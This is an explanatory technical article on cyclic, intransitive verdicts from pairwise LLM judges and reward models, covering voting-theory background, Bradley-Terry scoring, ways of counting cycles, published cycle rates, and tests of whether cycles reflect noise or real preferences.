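# Intransitive judgments in pairwise reward models and how candidate aggregation resolves them

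## What is an intransitive judgment by a pairwise judge?

A pairwise judge is a model that takes a prompt and two responses and returns a preference for one of the responses. Language model developers use these judges to pick the best of several responses and to reward good responses during training. A judge's verdicts are intransitive when response A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so that no ranking of the three responses agrees with all three verdicts.

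In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet noticed that majority votes can form a cycle even when every voter has a consistent ranking. Suppose a third of the voters rank three options A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Most of the vocabulary for cycles comes from voting theory, with responses in place of electoral candidates. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes how one language model can produce a cycle by itself when it chooses repeatedly between items on a fixed list.

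### From sampling to training

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield a different response each time. Researchers call the model that writes the responses the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. For a single prompt, such as a request to summarise a news article, the policy writes n responses, called candidates, and a second model assesses them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish three uses for the assessment: selecting among responses when the model is in use, building training data, and supplying rewards during training.

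The simplest use of a model's assessments is to select among responses. In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n candidates from the policy, keeps the one with the best assessment and discards the rest, leaving the policy unchanged. If the assessing model scores every response, the developer keeps the candidate with the highest score, as in *Improving Large Vision and Language Models by Learning from a Panel* (2025).

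A developer can train a policy on pairs of candidates for the same prompt, with the good one labelled "chosen" and the bad one "rejected", so that the chosen candidate becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. In online reinforcement learning, the policy generates new candidates throughout training. Each candidate receives a numerical reward, and each update shifts probability towards candidates with high rewards, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm, samples a group of candidates for each prompt and, as *IRPM* (2026) explains, uses the group's average reward as a baseline. Candidates with rewards above the average become more probable, and those below it become less probable.

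*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) describes the usual training data for a judge as a prompt, two responses sampled from the model being improved, and a human annotator's label for the better one. Each response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with only N/2 comparisons. Such data cannot contain a cycle, because a cycle requires at least three comparisons among the same few responses. Cycles can appear only later, when the trained judge compares the candidates for one prompt with each other.

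### Scoring one response or comparing two

A scalar reward model takes the prompt and one response, and outputs one number. A pairwise judge takes the prompt and both responses together. They differ in what they take as input when judging, since scalar models are usually trained on pairs too. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) classifies the standard reward model, which learns from pairs but scores each response alone, as pointwise. It classifies PairRM, which compares two responses directly, as pairwise. Some judges read both responses and write a score for each, but they are still pairwise because a response's score can change depending on the other response.

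*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes two ways to build a pairwise judge. One joins the prompt and both responses into a single text, with separators between them, and trains a classifier on top of a language model to predict the winner. The other uses a prompt that tells the model it is an expert rater of summaries, gives it a text with two summaries, and asks it to choose by answering 1 or 2. In both designs, the order of the responses can affect the verdict because a language model processes text from left to right. *Think Before You Score* (2026), which studies reward models for image generation, reports an inconsistency rate of 54.7% for the language model Qwen3.5-9B when the two candidates are swapped.

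The usual remedy is to run the judge on each pair in both orders and average the results. *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this and also repeats each query five times. Averaging makes the two probabilities for a pair consistent, so if A beats B with probability 0.7, B beats A with probability 0.3. It does not make three different pairs consistent with each other, so cycles can remain.

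Pairwise comparisons also require more computation. Scoring 16 candidates takes 16 runs of a scalar model, whereas comparing every pair takes 120 runs of a pairwise judge, or 240 if it judges each pair in both orders. *Think Before You Score* gives this extra computation as a reason to train the policy on separate scores. But a pairwise judge can compare two responses directly, which helps when relative quality matters more than an absolute grade.

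### Why one score per response rules out cycles

Most scalar reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which is familiar from the ranking of sports teams. It gives each response y a score r(y) and turns the difference of two scores into a probability:

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function. It equals ½ when the scores are equal and rises towards 1 as y pulls ahead. Training adjusts the scores so that the responses which annotators preferred get high probabilities of winning; in formal terms, it minimises the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). If "beats" means winning with probability above ½, two lines show that a cycle is impossible:

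1. If A beats B and B beats C, then r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C).
2. Hence r(A) > r(C), so A beats C, and C cannot beat A.

This argument uses only the order of numbers, so it does not depend on the logistic curve. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves in general that, leaving exact ties aside, some assignment of scores agrees with every majority preference if and only if the preferences contain no cycle. The two lines above show that a cycle rules out such scores. Conversely, if there is no cycle, the responses can be ranked, and any numbers that decrease from the top of the ranking to the bottom will work. These numbers are enough for selection because, as Sun and colleagues point out, only the order of the scores affects which response comes out on top.

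A model can represent a cycle if it stores more than one number for each response. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, proposes a model that stores a vector next to the score.

### Four candidates and their cycle

Suppose a policy writes four candidates, A, B, C and D, for one prompt, and a pairwise judge compares all six pairs in both orders. The results fill a preference matrix, where each entry is the probability that the row candidate beats the column candidate.

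| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| **B** | 0.10 | – | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| **C** | 0.65 | 0.42 | – | 0.70 |
| **D** | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.30 | – |

Entries that mirror each other across the diagonal add up to 1. Replacing every entry above ½ with an arrow from winner to loser gives the tournament graph:

```
A → B → C → A
A → D    B → D    C → D
```

Each arrow shows which candidate won but not how strongly the judge preferred it. A's narrow win over D (0.55) and B's near-certain one (0.95) get the same kind of arrow, so a procedure that uses only the graph has less information than one that uses the matrix.

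A, B and C form a cycle, a closed chain of wins, and D loses to all three. The Bradley–Terry model fits this matrix poorly. Under that model, the odds along a chain multiply. A beats B at odds of 9 to 1 and B beats C at about 1.4 to 1, so A should beat C at about 12.4 to 1, a probability of 0.93, but the judge assigned 0.35.

Because the matrix holds probabilities, a developer who asks for only one verdict per pair may not see the cycle. If the verdicts are independent draws, the probability that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is 0.90 × 0.58 × 0.65, or about 0.34. In most of the other cases, the three verdicts form an ordinary ranking. How often researchers observe cycles therefore depends partly on how many times they query the judge about each pair.

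### Condorcet winners and the top cycle

A candidate that beats every other candidate head to head is a Condorcet winner. There can be at most one, and the example has none because A loses to C, B loses to A, C loses to B, and D loses to the other three.

If there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, there must be a cycle. Every candidate loses to at least one other, so from any candidate we can move to one that beats it, and then repeat the step. Because the number of candidates is finite, we must eventually return to one we have already visited, and the steps between the two visits form a cycle.

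A set of responses can contain a cycle and still have a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which the first beats the second with probability 0.51, the second beats the third with 0.51, and the third beats the first with 0.54. The fourth beats all of them, with probabilities of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51. For this reason, when Zhang and colleagues test a judge in *Back to Blackwell*, they measure the share of prompts with any cycle separately from the share with no Condorcet winner. Cycles among weak responses raise only the first share. Such a cycle need not matter to someone who wants only the best response, but it can still matter in reinforcement learning, because the weak responses receive rewards too.

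The top cycle is the smallest set of candidates whose members all beat everyone outside it. *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* (Contet, Grandi and Mengin, 2025) defines it equivalently as the set of candidates from which a path of arrows leads to every other candidate. In the example, the top cycle is A, B and C. A reaches C through B, for instance, while D reaches no one. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member of the top cycle. Otherwise, a cycle runs through all the members, as *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* (2021) shows.

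When there are no ties, a researcher can tell whether a set of candidates contains a cycle by checking only the triples, because the candidates in any longer cycle include three that form a cycle themselves. For example, if A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, the result between A and C creates a cycle of three. If C beats A, the cycle is A, B and C, and if A beats C, it is A, C and D. The same argument shortens any longer cycle step by step.

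### Why a cycle matters for selection and training

Best-of-n selection has to return one response, but whichever candidate the developer returns in the example, the judge prefers another. It prefers C over A with probability 0.65, A over B with probability 0.90, and B over C with probability 0.58. Its verdicts rule out only D. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every candidate, and any three distinct scores for A, B and C contradict at least one of these verdicts. *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang et al.) notes that under intransitive preferences there is often no well-defined optimal policy, since every response loses to some other response.

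Using the judge therefore requires an aggregation rule, which is any procedure that turns pairwise verdicts into a winner, a ranking, scores or a random choice. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) shuffles the candidates and compares each in turn with the best so far. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) offers a knockout bracket for finding the best response and Elo ratings, as used in chess, for scoring all of them. For training, a baseline in *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) uses each response's share of wins as its reward, and one method in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) averages each response's scores over all its comparisons, with each pair judged in both orders.

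Each of these procedures returns a winner or a set of rewards even if the verdicts contain a cycle, so the winner alone does not reveal one. Win counts can. If the judge gives one verdict per pair and follows the arrows above, A, B and C win two comparisons each and D wins none, whereas a ranking without ties would give counts of three, two, one and zero. With the matrix above, different rules favour different members of the cycle, so the choice of rule determines whether A, B or C wins.

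## How often do pairwise judges produce cycles?

Published rates of intransitive judgments range from 0% to 67%. Researchers test different judges on different texts, but much of the spread comes from what they count. Some count groups of three candidates, others count whole prompts, and some also treat certain patterns of ties as violations. A rate is therefore hard to interpret without its definition, the number of candidates, and the rate that random verdicts would give.

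### Counting cyclic triples

A triple, any three candidates for the same prompt, is the smallest set that can contain a cycle. If there are no ties, its three pairwise verdicts form either a ranking or a cycle. The most common measure of intransitivity is the share of triples that are cyclic, out of C(n,3) = n(n−1)(n−2)/6 triples for n candidates.

The statistician Maurice Kendall found a way to count cyclic triples without inspecting them one by one. It needs only s_i, the number of wins of each candidate i:

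cyclic triples = C(n,3) − Σ C(s_i, 2), where C(s, 2) = s(s−1)/2.

The formula works because a triple that forms a ranking has exactly one candidate that beats the other two, while a cyclic triple has none. A candidate with s wins beats both others in C(s, 2) triples, one for each pair of candidates it beats. Summing C(s, 2) over all candidates gives the number of ranked triples, and the rest are cyclic.

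In the example with candidates A, B, C and D, the win counts are 2, 2, 2 and 0. There are four triples, and the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3, so one triple (A, B and C) is cyclic. For an ordinary ranking, with win counts of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the sum is 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4, so no triple is cyclic.

Kendall's coefficient of consistence is 1 minus the ratio of the number of cyclic triples to the largest number possible. For n candidates, that maximum is (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even and (n³ − n)/24 if n is odd. Four candidates can have at most two cyclic triples, so the example has a coefficient of 0.5.

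Some researchers look only at chains, in which A beats B and B beats C, and measure how often A fails to beat C. This produces higher figures from the same verdicts, because a ranked triple contains one such chain and a cyclic triple contains three. In the example, one triple in four is cyclic, but three of the six chains are violations. If a share c of all triples is cyclic, the share of chains that are violations is 3c/(1 + 2c), or nearly three times c when c is small.

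### Counting prompts and comparing probabilities

A developer who selects or rewards responses one prompt at a time may care more about the share of prompts that contain a cycle. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this the cycle incidence rate in *Voting with the Graph*. They draw an arrow for each win and no arrow for a tie, and count a prompt if its graph contains a cycle of any length. A stricter measure is the share of prompts with no Condorcet winner. Without ties, this share cannot exceed the cycle incidence rate, because every graph without a Condorcet winner contains a cycle.

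All of these measures ignore how strongly the judge preferred the winner. Soft measures use the probabilities instead.

One soft test, strong stochastic transitivity, requires that if A probably beats B and B probably beats C, then A beats C with a probability at least as high as the larger of those two probabilities. The weak version requires only that A beat C at least half the time. In the example, A beats B with probability 0.90 and B beats D with probability 0.95, but A beats D with probability only 0.55. These three candidates pass the weak test because they can be ranked A, B, D, but they fail the strong one because 0.55 is below 0.95.

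Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measure the size of such discrepancies. For each pair in a triple, they use the Bradley–Terry model to predict the win probability from the judge's probabilities for the other two pairs. They compare this prediction with the judge's actual probability using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. They call the average divergence over the three pairs the soft non-transitivity deviation. In the example, the divergence for A and C is large because the predicted probability is 0.93 and the actual probability is 0.35.

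### What random verdicts would give

If a judge decides every comparison by flipping a coin, a quarter of candidate triples are cyclic on average, regardless of the number of candidates. The three comparisons in a triple have eight equally likely outcomes, and two of these are cycles, one in each direction.

The share of prompts with a cycle depends on the number of candidates. There are 2^C(n,2) tournament graphs for n candidates, and only n! of them are rankings. With four candidates, 24 of the 64 graphs are rankings, and the other 40 (62.5%) contain a cycle. If each comparison is an independent fair coin flip, a given candidate wins all n − 1 of its comparisons with probability 1/2^(n−1). At most one candidate can do so, so the probability that there is a Condorcet winner is n/2^(n−1).

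| Candidates | Triples | Average cyclic triples | Graphs with a cycle | Graphs with no Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 88.3% | 68.8% |
| 8 | 56 | 14 | 99.98% | 93.8% |
| 16 | 560 | 140 | nearly 100% | 99.95% |

A judge can be far more accurate than chance and still produce cycles for most prompts if there are enough candidates. Suppose its verdicts follow a fixed ranking, except that each is independently reversed with probability 2%. About 2% of triples are then cyclic, whatever the number of candidates, but the share of prompts with at least one cycle rises from about 6% with four candidates to 34% with eight and 88% with sixteen. Liu and colleagues simulated judges with higher error rates on 8 to 12 candidates. When 10% of verdicts were random errors, 94.7% of the graphs contained a cycle, and when 30% were,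 99.9% did. Because the share of prompts with a cycle depends on the number of candidates, they always measure the cycle incidence rate with four.

### Few cyclic triples but many affected prompts

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) found this contrast in real judgments. The study took eight summaries for each of 30 documents from SummEval, a collection of news summaries written by different systems. Four language models compared every pair of summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Each model made each comparison three times, so the queries could not be split evenly between the two orders of the summaries.

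Eight summaries make 56 triples per document, so even a 1% chance of a cycle per triple can leave many documents with at least one cycle. On coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples were cyclic, depending on the judge, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cyclic triple. The table compares the observed share of such documents with the share expected if cycles occurred independently across triples.

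| Judge | Cyclic triples | Documents with a cycle, if independent | Documents with a cycle, observed | Cyclic triples in the worst document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% | 36% | 33.3% | 2 of 56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 55% | 46.7% | 4 of 56 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 71% | 50.0% | 8 of 56 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 90% | 50.0% | 17 of 56 |

The observed shares are lower than the independent ones because cyclic triples cluster. Each verdict belongs to six triples, so one surprising verdict can make several of them cyclic. For example, if the lowest-ranked of eight candidates beats the highest and every other verdict follows the ranking, all six triples containing both are cyclic. Mistral Small had as many documents with a cycle as Qwen but nearly twice as many cyclic triples, so its cycles were more concentrated. Its worst document had 17 cyclic triples, more than the 14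 that random coin flips would produce on average and close to the maximum of 20.

The frequency of cycles also depended on the criterion. On fluency, two thirds of the documents had a cycle with Llama as the judge and 60% with Qwen. Gupta and Kumar point out that nearly all SummEval summaries are fluent, which leaves a judge little to distinguish them by.

*Who can we trust?* (2026) also reports that cycle rates on SummEval vary widely between judges and between criteria. The paper proposes a method for combining several judges that estimates each judge's reliability. These estimates correlated at 0.90 with the share of a judge's judgments that were free of cycles.

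### Four-candidate benchmarks and long answers

Liu and colleagues measured the cycle incidence rate on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models in which each prompt comes with one good response and three worse ones. GPT-5.2 produced a cycle for 5.0% of prompts and DeepSeek-V3.2 for 8.2%. About 92% of comparisons had a winner, and the rest were ties.

These rates look much lower than the 33% to 67% of documents in the SummEval study, but most of the difference may come from having four candidates instead of eight. Without ties, a four-candidate graph that contains a cycle has one or two cyclic triples out of four. A cycle incidence rate of 5.0% therefore corresponds to between 1.3% and 2.5% cyclic triples, and a rate of 8.2% to between 2.1% and 4.1%. The conversion is approximate because of the ties, but it gives roughly the range that Gupta and Kumar found.

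A similar adjustment applies to judgments of long answers. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a large dataset of human preferences between long-form answers to questions, reports transitivity violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. The test starts from two comparisons that share an answer. If the shared answer wins both, the paper classes the case as "not testable", because the third comparison could not create a cycle. This leaves chains, in which the shared answer wins one comparison and loses the other. If the reported rates cover only these testable cases, random judgments would produce cycles in 50% of them, compared with 25% of all triples. The models' rates would then correspond to cycles in about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triples.

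*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on responses from two public preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. It took cases where A beat B and B beat C, and counted a violation whenever A did not beat C. The violation rate was 10.8% for overall quality and 8.5% for instruction following. If these rates are shares of those cases and few of the violations are ties, about 4% and 3% of all triples would be cycles.

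After conversion to a common scale, most of these judges produce cycles in roughly 1% to 6% of triples, well below the 25% expected from coin flips. The studies are still not fully comparable because their judges, texts and treatment of ties differ.

### How ties change the count

Xu and colleagues studied AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions that ranks language models by having a judge compare their responses. They chose sets of three models and asked GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo to compare the models' responses to each instruction in pairs. They showed each judge every pair twice in each order and averaged the resulting probabilities.

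They called a comparison a tie if the average fell between 0.475 and 0.525, so their measure counts both cycles and inconsistent ties, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C. They repeated the analysis without the tie band, which leaves almost only strict cycles. The table gives the share of instructions with a violation for four triples of models. The triples differ in how far apart their models are on the AlpacaEval leaderboard.

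| Gap from A to B, and from B to C | GPT-4-Turbo, with tie band | GPT-4-Turbo, without | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, large | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Large, small | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Small, large | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Small, small | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo violates transitivity for more than a fifth of instructions with the tie band, but the rate stays below 2% without it. The likely reason is that the judge strongly prefers one position in the prompt. For over 96% of instructions, at least one of its three verdicts changed when the researchers swapped the order of the responses. Averaging the two orders then gives many probabilities close to ½, which the tie band turns into ties. Xu and colleagues suggest that the small differences that remain come from other fixed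 biases, such as a preference for longer answers, which never produces a cycle if the judge always follows it.

A low rate of strict cycles therefore doesn't prove that a judge is good. The soft measure does separate the two models. The deviation was about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo in all four cases, and between 0.11 and 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo.

The non-transitivity ratio in *TrustJudge* (2025) also combines the two kinds of violation, counting a group of responses if it contains either a broken chain of wins or two ties next to a win. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, report them separately. They asked six small and medium-sized language models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma-3-12B, to compare pairs of human-written texts. The texts were student essays and school reading passages, and the judges compared the passages on how easy they were to understand. Each judge saw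 each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie.

Under this rule, strict cycles made up 0.0% of triples for every judge on both collections. At most 4.9% of triples had two wins and a tie where the wins implied that the third pair should not be tied. Between 3.6% and 29.3% had two ties and a win. Gemma-3-4B had the highest figures, and it kept the same verdict after a swap for only 22% of the reading passages and 34% of the essays.

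Brocai and Becker argue that a judge can reasonably tie A with B and B with C, yet prefer A to C. A may be slightly better than B, and B slightly better than C, with both differences too small for the judge to detect, while the difference between A and C is large enough. Such a triple also causes less trouble for selection than a cycle, because A loses to neither B nor C.

Letting a judge declare ties can remove cycles and still raise a measure of intransitivity that includes ties, which explains an apparent conflict between two studies. Liu and colleagues tried four prompts with the judge Qwen3-32B and found cycle incidence rates between 2.3% and 6.7%. The highest rate came from a prompt that told the judge to reserve ties for responses of truly equal quality. They explain that cautious prompts lead to many ties, which leaves fewer strict preferences that could form a cycle. Xu and colleagues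 found more violations when they allowed ties, but their count includes transitivity violations that involve ties.

### Closeness in quality

In the AlpacaEval experiment, GPT-4-Turbo violated transitivity most often when all three models were close in quality. With the tie band, the rate was about twice as high for three similar models as for three models far apart. Without it, the rate was more than ten times as high, although this compares 23 instructions with 2. Xu and colleagues extended the analysis to all ordered triples of 20 models and again found that violations peaked among models with similar scores. GPT-3.5-Turbo showed no such pattern in the four triples.

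One close pair is not enough to produce a cycle. Suppose the right ranking is A, B, C. If the judge reverses only the verdict between A and B, the result is still a ranking, B, A, C. A cycle occurs only if the judge reverses just the verdict between A and C, which are furthest apart, or reverses both of the other verdicts but not that one. Either is likely only when all three candidates are close enough for the judge to confuse them.

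*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) shows that most reversals occur in close comparisons. The paper tests JEV, a model that compares texts, on replications of political science studies. In one study, JEV judged 27,367 pairs of statements in both orders without declaring a tie. When its chosen option had a probability below ½ (possible, presumably, because a tie was a third option), swapping the statements changed the winner 37% of the time. The rate fell to 1.4% for probabilities between 0.70 and 0.85, and none of the 12,103 verdicts above 0.95 changed. The least certain fifth of the pairs accounted for about 84% of all reversals.

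The same paper reports a complete round robin of 80 responses, in which JEV produced 639 cyclic triples out of 82,160, or 0.8%, with a coefficient of consistence of 0.97. In another test, JEV satisfied weak stochastic transitivity in 98.4% of 11,841 ordered triples but strong stochastic transitivity in only 80.2%, so its preferences were much more consistent in direction than in strength.

Brocai and Becker found a similar pattern with other judges. On the reading passages, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after a swap for 66% of the pairs that human raters placed closest together and 96% of the pairs they placed furthest apart. A judge tested on responses of very unequal quality will therefore produce fewer cycles than the same judge tested on responses of similar quality.

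### The order of responses and the judge's prompt

Xu and colleagues also found that GPT-4-Turbo's judgments violated transitivity more often when its probabilities depended more on the order of the two responses. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging produced 17% to 44% fewer violations than assigning the order at random. The reduction was smallest for the three similar models. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging slightly increased violations because it created so many ties.

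They also tried six versions of the judge's prompt on the three similar models. In some, the judge reasoned in writing before choosing (chain of thought). In others, it received a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the instruction, or could declare a tie. The table shows how many of the 805 instructions had a violation.

| Prompt | With tie band | Without tie band |
|---|---|---|
| Direct choice | 68 | 23 |
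| Direct choice, checklist | 64 | 23 |
| Reasoning first | 153 | 47 |
| Reasoning first, checklist | 177 | 52 |
| Reasoning first, ties allowed | 144 | 92 |
| Reasoning first, checklist, ties allowed | 193 | 139 |

The checklist alone made almost no difference. Written reasoning more than doubled the number of violations, even though it made the judge less sensitive to order. The number of instructions for which all three verdicts stayed the same when the order was swapped rose from 217 to 301. A prompt change can therefore make a judge more consistent between the two orders of one pair but less consistent across three pairs. Nearly all the violations still came from instructions with at least one order-dependent verdict, including 67 of the 68 with the direct prompt.

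Cycles mostly disappear when researchers average over many prompts. Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's probabilities over all 805 instructions and found no cycle among the 20 models. When they repeated the calculation with one query per pair in a random order, a cycle appeared: Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat. Leaderboards benefit from this averaging, but best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning do not because they need a result for each prompt.

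### Several samples from one policy

Most of these measurements compare outputs from different systems or texts by different people. In selection and training, the candidates usually come from a single policy, so they may be closer in quality. That would make cycles more likely, so benchmark rates may underestimate how often cycles occur in selection and training. Two studies measured cycles among candidates from a single policy.

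In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang and colleagues sampled varying numbers of responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of 100 prompts and used Qwen3-14B as the judge. Another language model wrote a checklist of requirements for each prompt, and the researchers compared two ways to use it. In joint judging, the judge sees the full checklist and gives one overall verdict for each pair of responses. In item-by-item judging, it compares the two responses on one requirement at a time, and the researchers look for cycles within each requirement.

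With enough responses per prompt, both methods frequently produced cycles and often left no Condorcet winner, despite averaging over both orders and repeated queries. Item-by-item judging made both outcomes less common but did not eliminate them. The paper presents these frequencies only in a chart.

The lower rate for item-by-item judging applies to the separate verdicts on each requirement, not necessarily to an overall verdict built from them. Zhang and colleagues calculate the shares for each requirement and then average them. A developer who wants one winner per prompt must still combine the verdicts, which can create new cycles, just as majority voting can among voters with consistent rankings.

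Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, sampled eight solutions per problem from one model. The problems came from mathematics competitions, a difficult multiple-choice exam and two chess tasks. In their selection method, each judge compares solutions on one aspect, such as logical soundness or the handling of edge cases. For each aspect, they calculated the share of solution triples with transitive verdicts.

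Transitivity held in 93.2% to 97.5% of triples when Gemini-2.5-Flash was the judge and in 89.2% to 95.7% when GPT-5-mini was. The edge-case judges had the lowest rates for both models. The logical-soundness judge had the highest rate for Gemini-2.5-Flash, while the judges that looked for mistakes and checked factual accuracy tied for the highest for GPT-5-mini. With eight candidates, failure rates of 2.5% to 10.8% mean an average of 1.4 to 6 intransitive triples per problem. These failure rates are higher than most of those for outputs from different systems.

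Part of the difference may come from the procedure. When a judge's verdict changed with the order of the two solutions, Guan and Du picked the winner at random, which can create cycles. Brocai and Becker recorded a tie in those cases and found no strict cycles. GPT-5-mini had a stronger order bias than Gemini-2.5-Flash on GPT-5.2's solutions, choosing the first solution only 32% to 36% of the time, and was less transitive on every aspect. The judges could also express no preference, so some of the transitivity failures may involve ties.

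The figures also apply to individual judges, whereas the selection method has five aspect judges vote on each pair. Guan and Du did not report how often the majority verdicts were transitive. Voting could remove cycles by outvoting isolated errors, or add them as Condorcet described. Neither study tested the same judge on a matching set of outputs from different systems, so the effect of sampling from one policy remains uncertain.

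### Trained reward models and recent judges

Every judge with a known cycle rate on naturally occurring responses, except possibly JEV, is a general language model prompted to compare texts. No one appears to have published a cycle rate for a trained pairwise reward model on ordinary samples from a policy. The rates for prompted judges may not apply to trained models, because a trained model learns from many human or machine preferences and outputs a probability directly.

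Researchers have tested trained models on cycles that they built themselves. Zhang and colleagues, in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, started from UltraFeedback, where each response has separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. They looked for three responses where A was rated above B on one criterion, B above C on a second, and C above A on a third. They then labelled each pair by its own criterion, which produced four datasets of 216 to 363 cyclic examples. Huang and colleagues built similar cycles and added a fourth response that beats the other three, so each set has both a cycle and a Condorcet winner. Such data can show whether a model can learn a cycle, but not how often a judge would produce one, because the number of cycles depends on the researchers' choices.

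There also appear to be no published cycle rates for language models released in late 2026. The most recent general models in these studies are GPT-5.2 and the small GPT-5.4 models. Newer judges may well make fewer errors on easy pairs, but the policies they assess are improving too, and a better judge can still produce cycles if the candidates are harder to tell apart.

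## Are the cycles noise or real preferences?

Cycles have two main explanations. The judge may have one underlying ranking of the candidates, with random errors that sometimes reverse a verdict. Or its preferences may themselves be cyclic, so that it would favour A over B, B over C and C over A no matter how often a developer repeated the comparisons.

How a developer should aggregate judgments depends on whether the cycles are noise or real preferences. If they are noise, there is a hidden best candidate, and the developer can find it by querying the judge more often and averaging. An aggregation rule is then an estimator of that candidate, and some rules will be more accurate than others. If a cycle is real, more queries only confirm it. Since there is no hidden winner, the developer has to decide on other grounds how to choose among A, B and C.

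### What random errors predict

Suppose a judge follows the Bradley–Terry model and prefers candidate 1 to 2, and 2 to 3, with probability 0.70 each. The odds are 7 to 3 in both cases, so candidate 1 should beat 3 at odds of 49 to 9, a probability of 0.845. The underlying ranking is 1, 2, 3, but single verdicts can form a cycle in two ways:

- 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 1: 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.155 = 0.076
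- 2 beats 1, 3 beats 2, 1 beats 3: 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.845 = 0.076

Together they make a cycle about 15% of the time. The first way requires one unlikely error and the second requires two likelier ones, and under Bradley–Terry the two always balance. If w = e^r for a candidate with score r, then i beats j with probability w_i/(w_i + w_j), and both products equal

w₁w₂w₃ / ((w₁ + w₂)(w₂ + w₃)(w₁ + w₃)).

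A developer can test whether the cycles are noise by querying the judge about all three pairs, repeating the round many times, and counting the cycles in each direction. In 100 rounds of this example, Bradley–Terry noise should produce about 15 cycles, split roughly evenly between the two directions. Under that noise, the probability that ten cycles would all run the same way is 0.2%. In the four-candidate example from the first section, by contrast, A → B → C → A occurs in 34% of rounds and the reverse cycle in 1.5%.

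If cycles keep running in the same direction, that is evidence against Bradley–Terry noise, but not against every kind of noise. Suppose the judge has a fixed ranking of three candidates and gets each pair wrong 10% of the time, however far apart the two candidates are. The cycle that needs one error then has a probability of 8.1%, and the cycle that needs two has a probability of 0.9%, so 90% of cycles run the same way. The imbalance is much smaller if errors become rarer as the gap in quality grows. Replacing the logistic curve with a normal one, for instance, gives probabilities of 7.2% and 7.7% in the first example.

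In a second test, the developer queries each pair repeatedly and takes the majority verdict. This works for any noise that leaves the better candidate winning more than half the time. As the number of queries grows, cycles disappear if the judge has one underlying ranking, but become more common if its probabilities are cyclic. The table compares the Bradley–Terry example with candidates A, B and C from the first section, assuming independent queries.

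| Queries per pair | Cycle among 1, 2 and 3 | Cycle among A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 35% |
| 3 | 8% | 44% |
| 11 | 1% | 60% |
| 101 | nearly 0% | about 95% |

Three queries per pair are clearly not enough to separate the accounts.

### Are random errors common enough?

If a judge reverses each verdict with the same probability e, a share e(1 − e) of triples are cyclic. Random errors in only 1% to 6.5% of verdicts would therefore be enough to produce the rates of cyclic triples reported for most judges, which are roughly 1% to 6%.

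A judge can change its verdict when it repeats a comparison. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. Independent errors at that rate would make about 12% of triples cyclic even if the judge's underlying preferences were transitive. The rate varied widely across questions. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on 8 questions and GPT-4.1-mini never did on 10, while each judge departed from its majority more than 20% of the time on 8 questions. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality and randomized their order, so some of the changes may reflect order.

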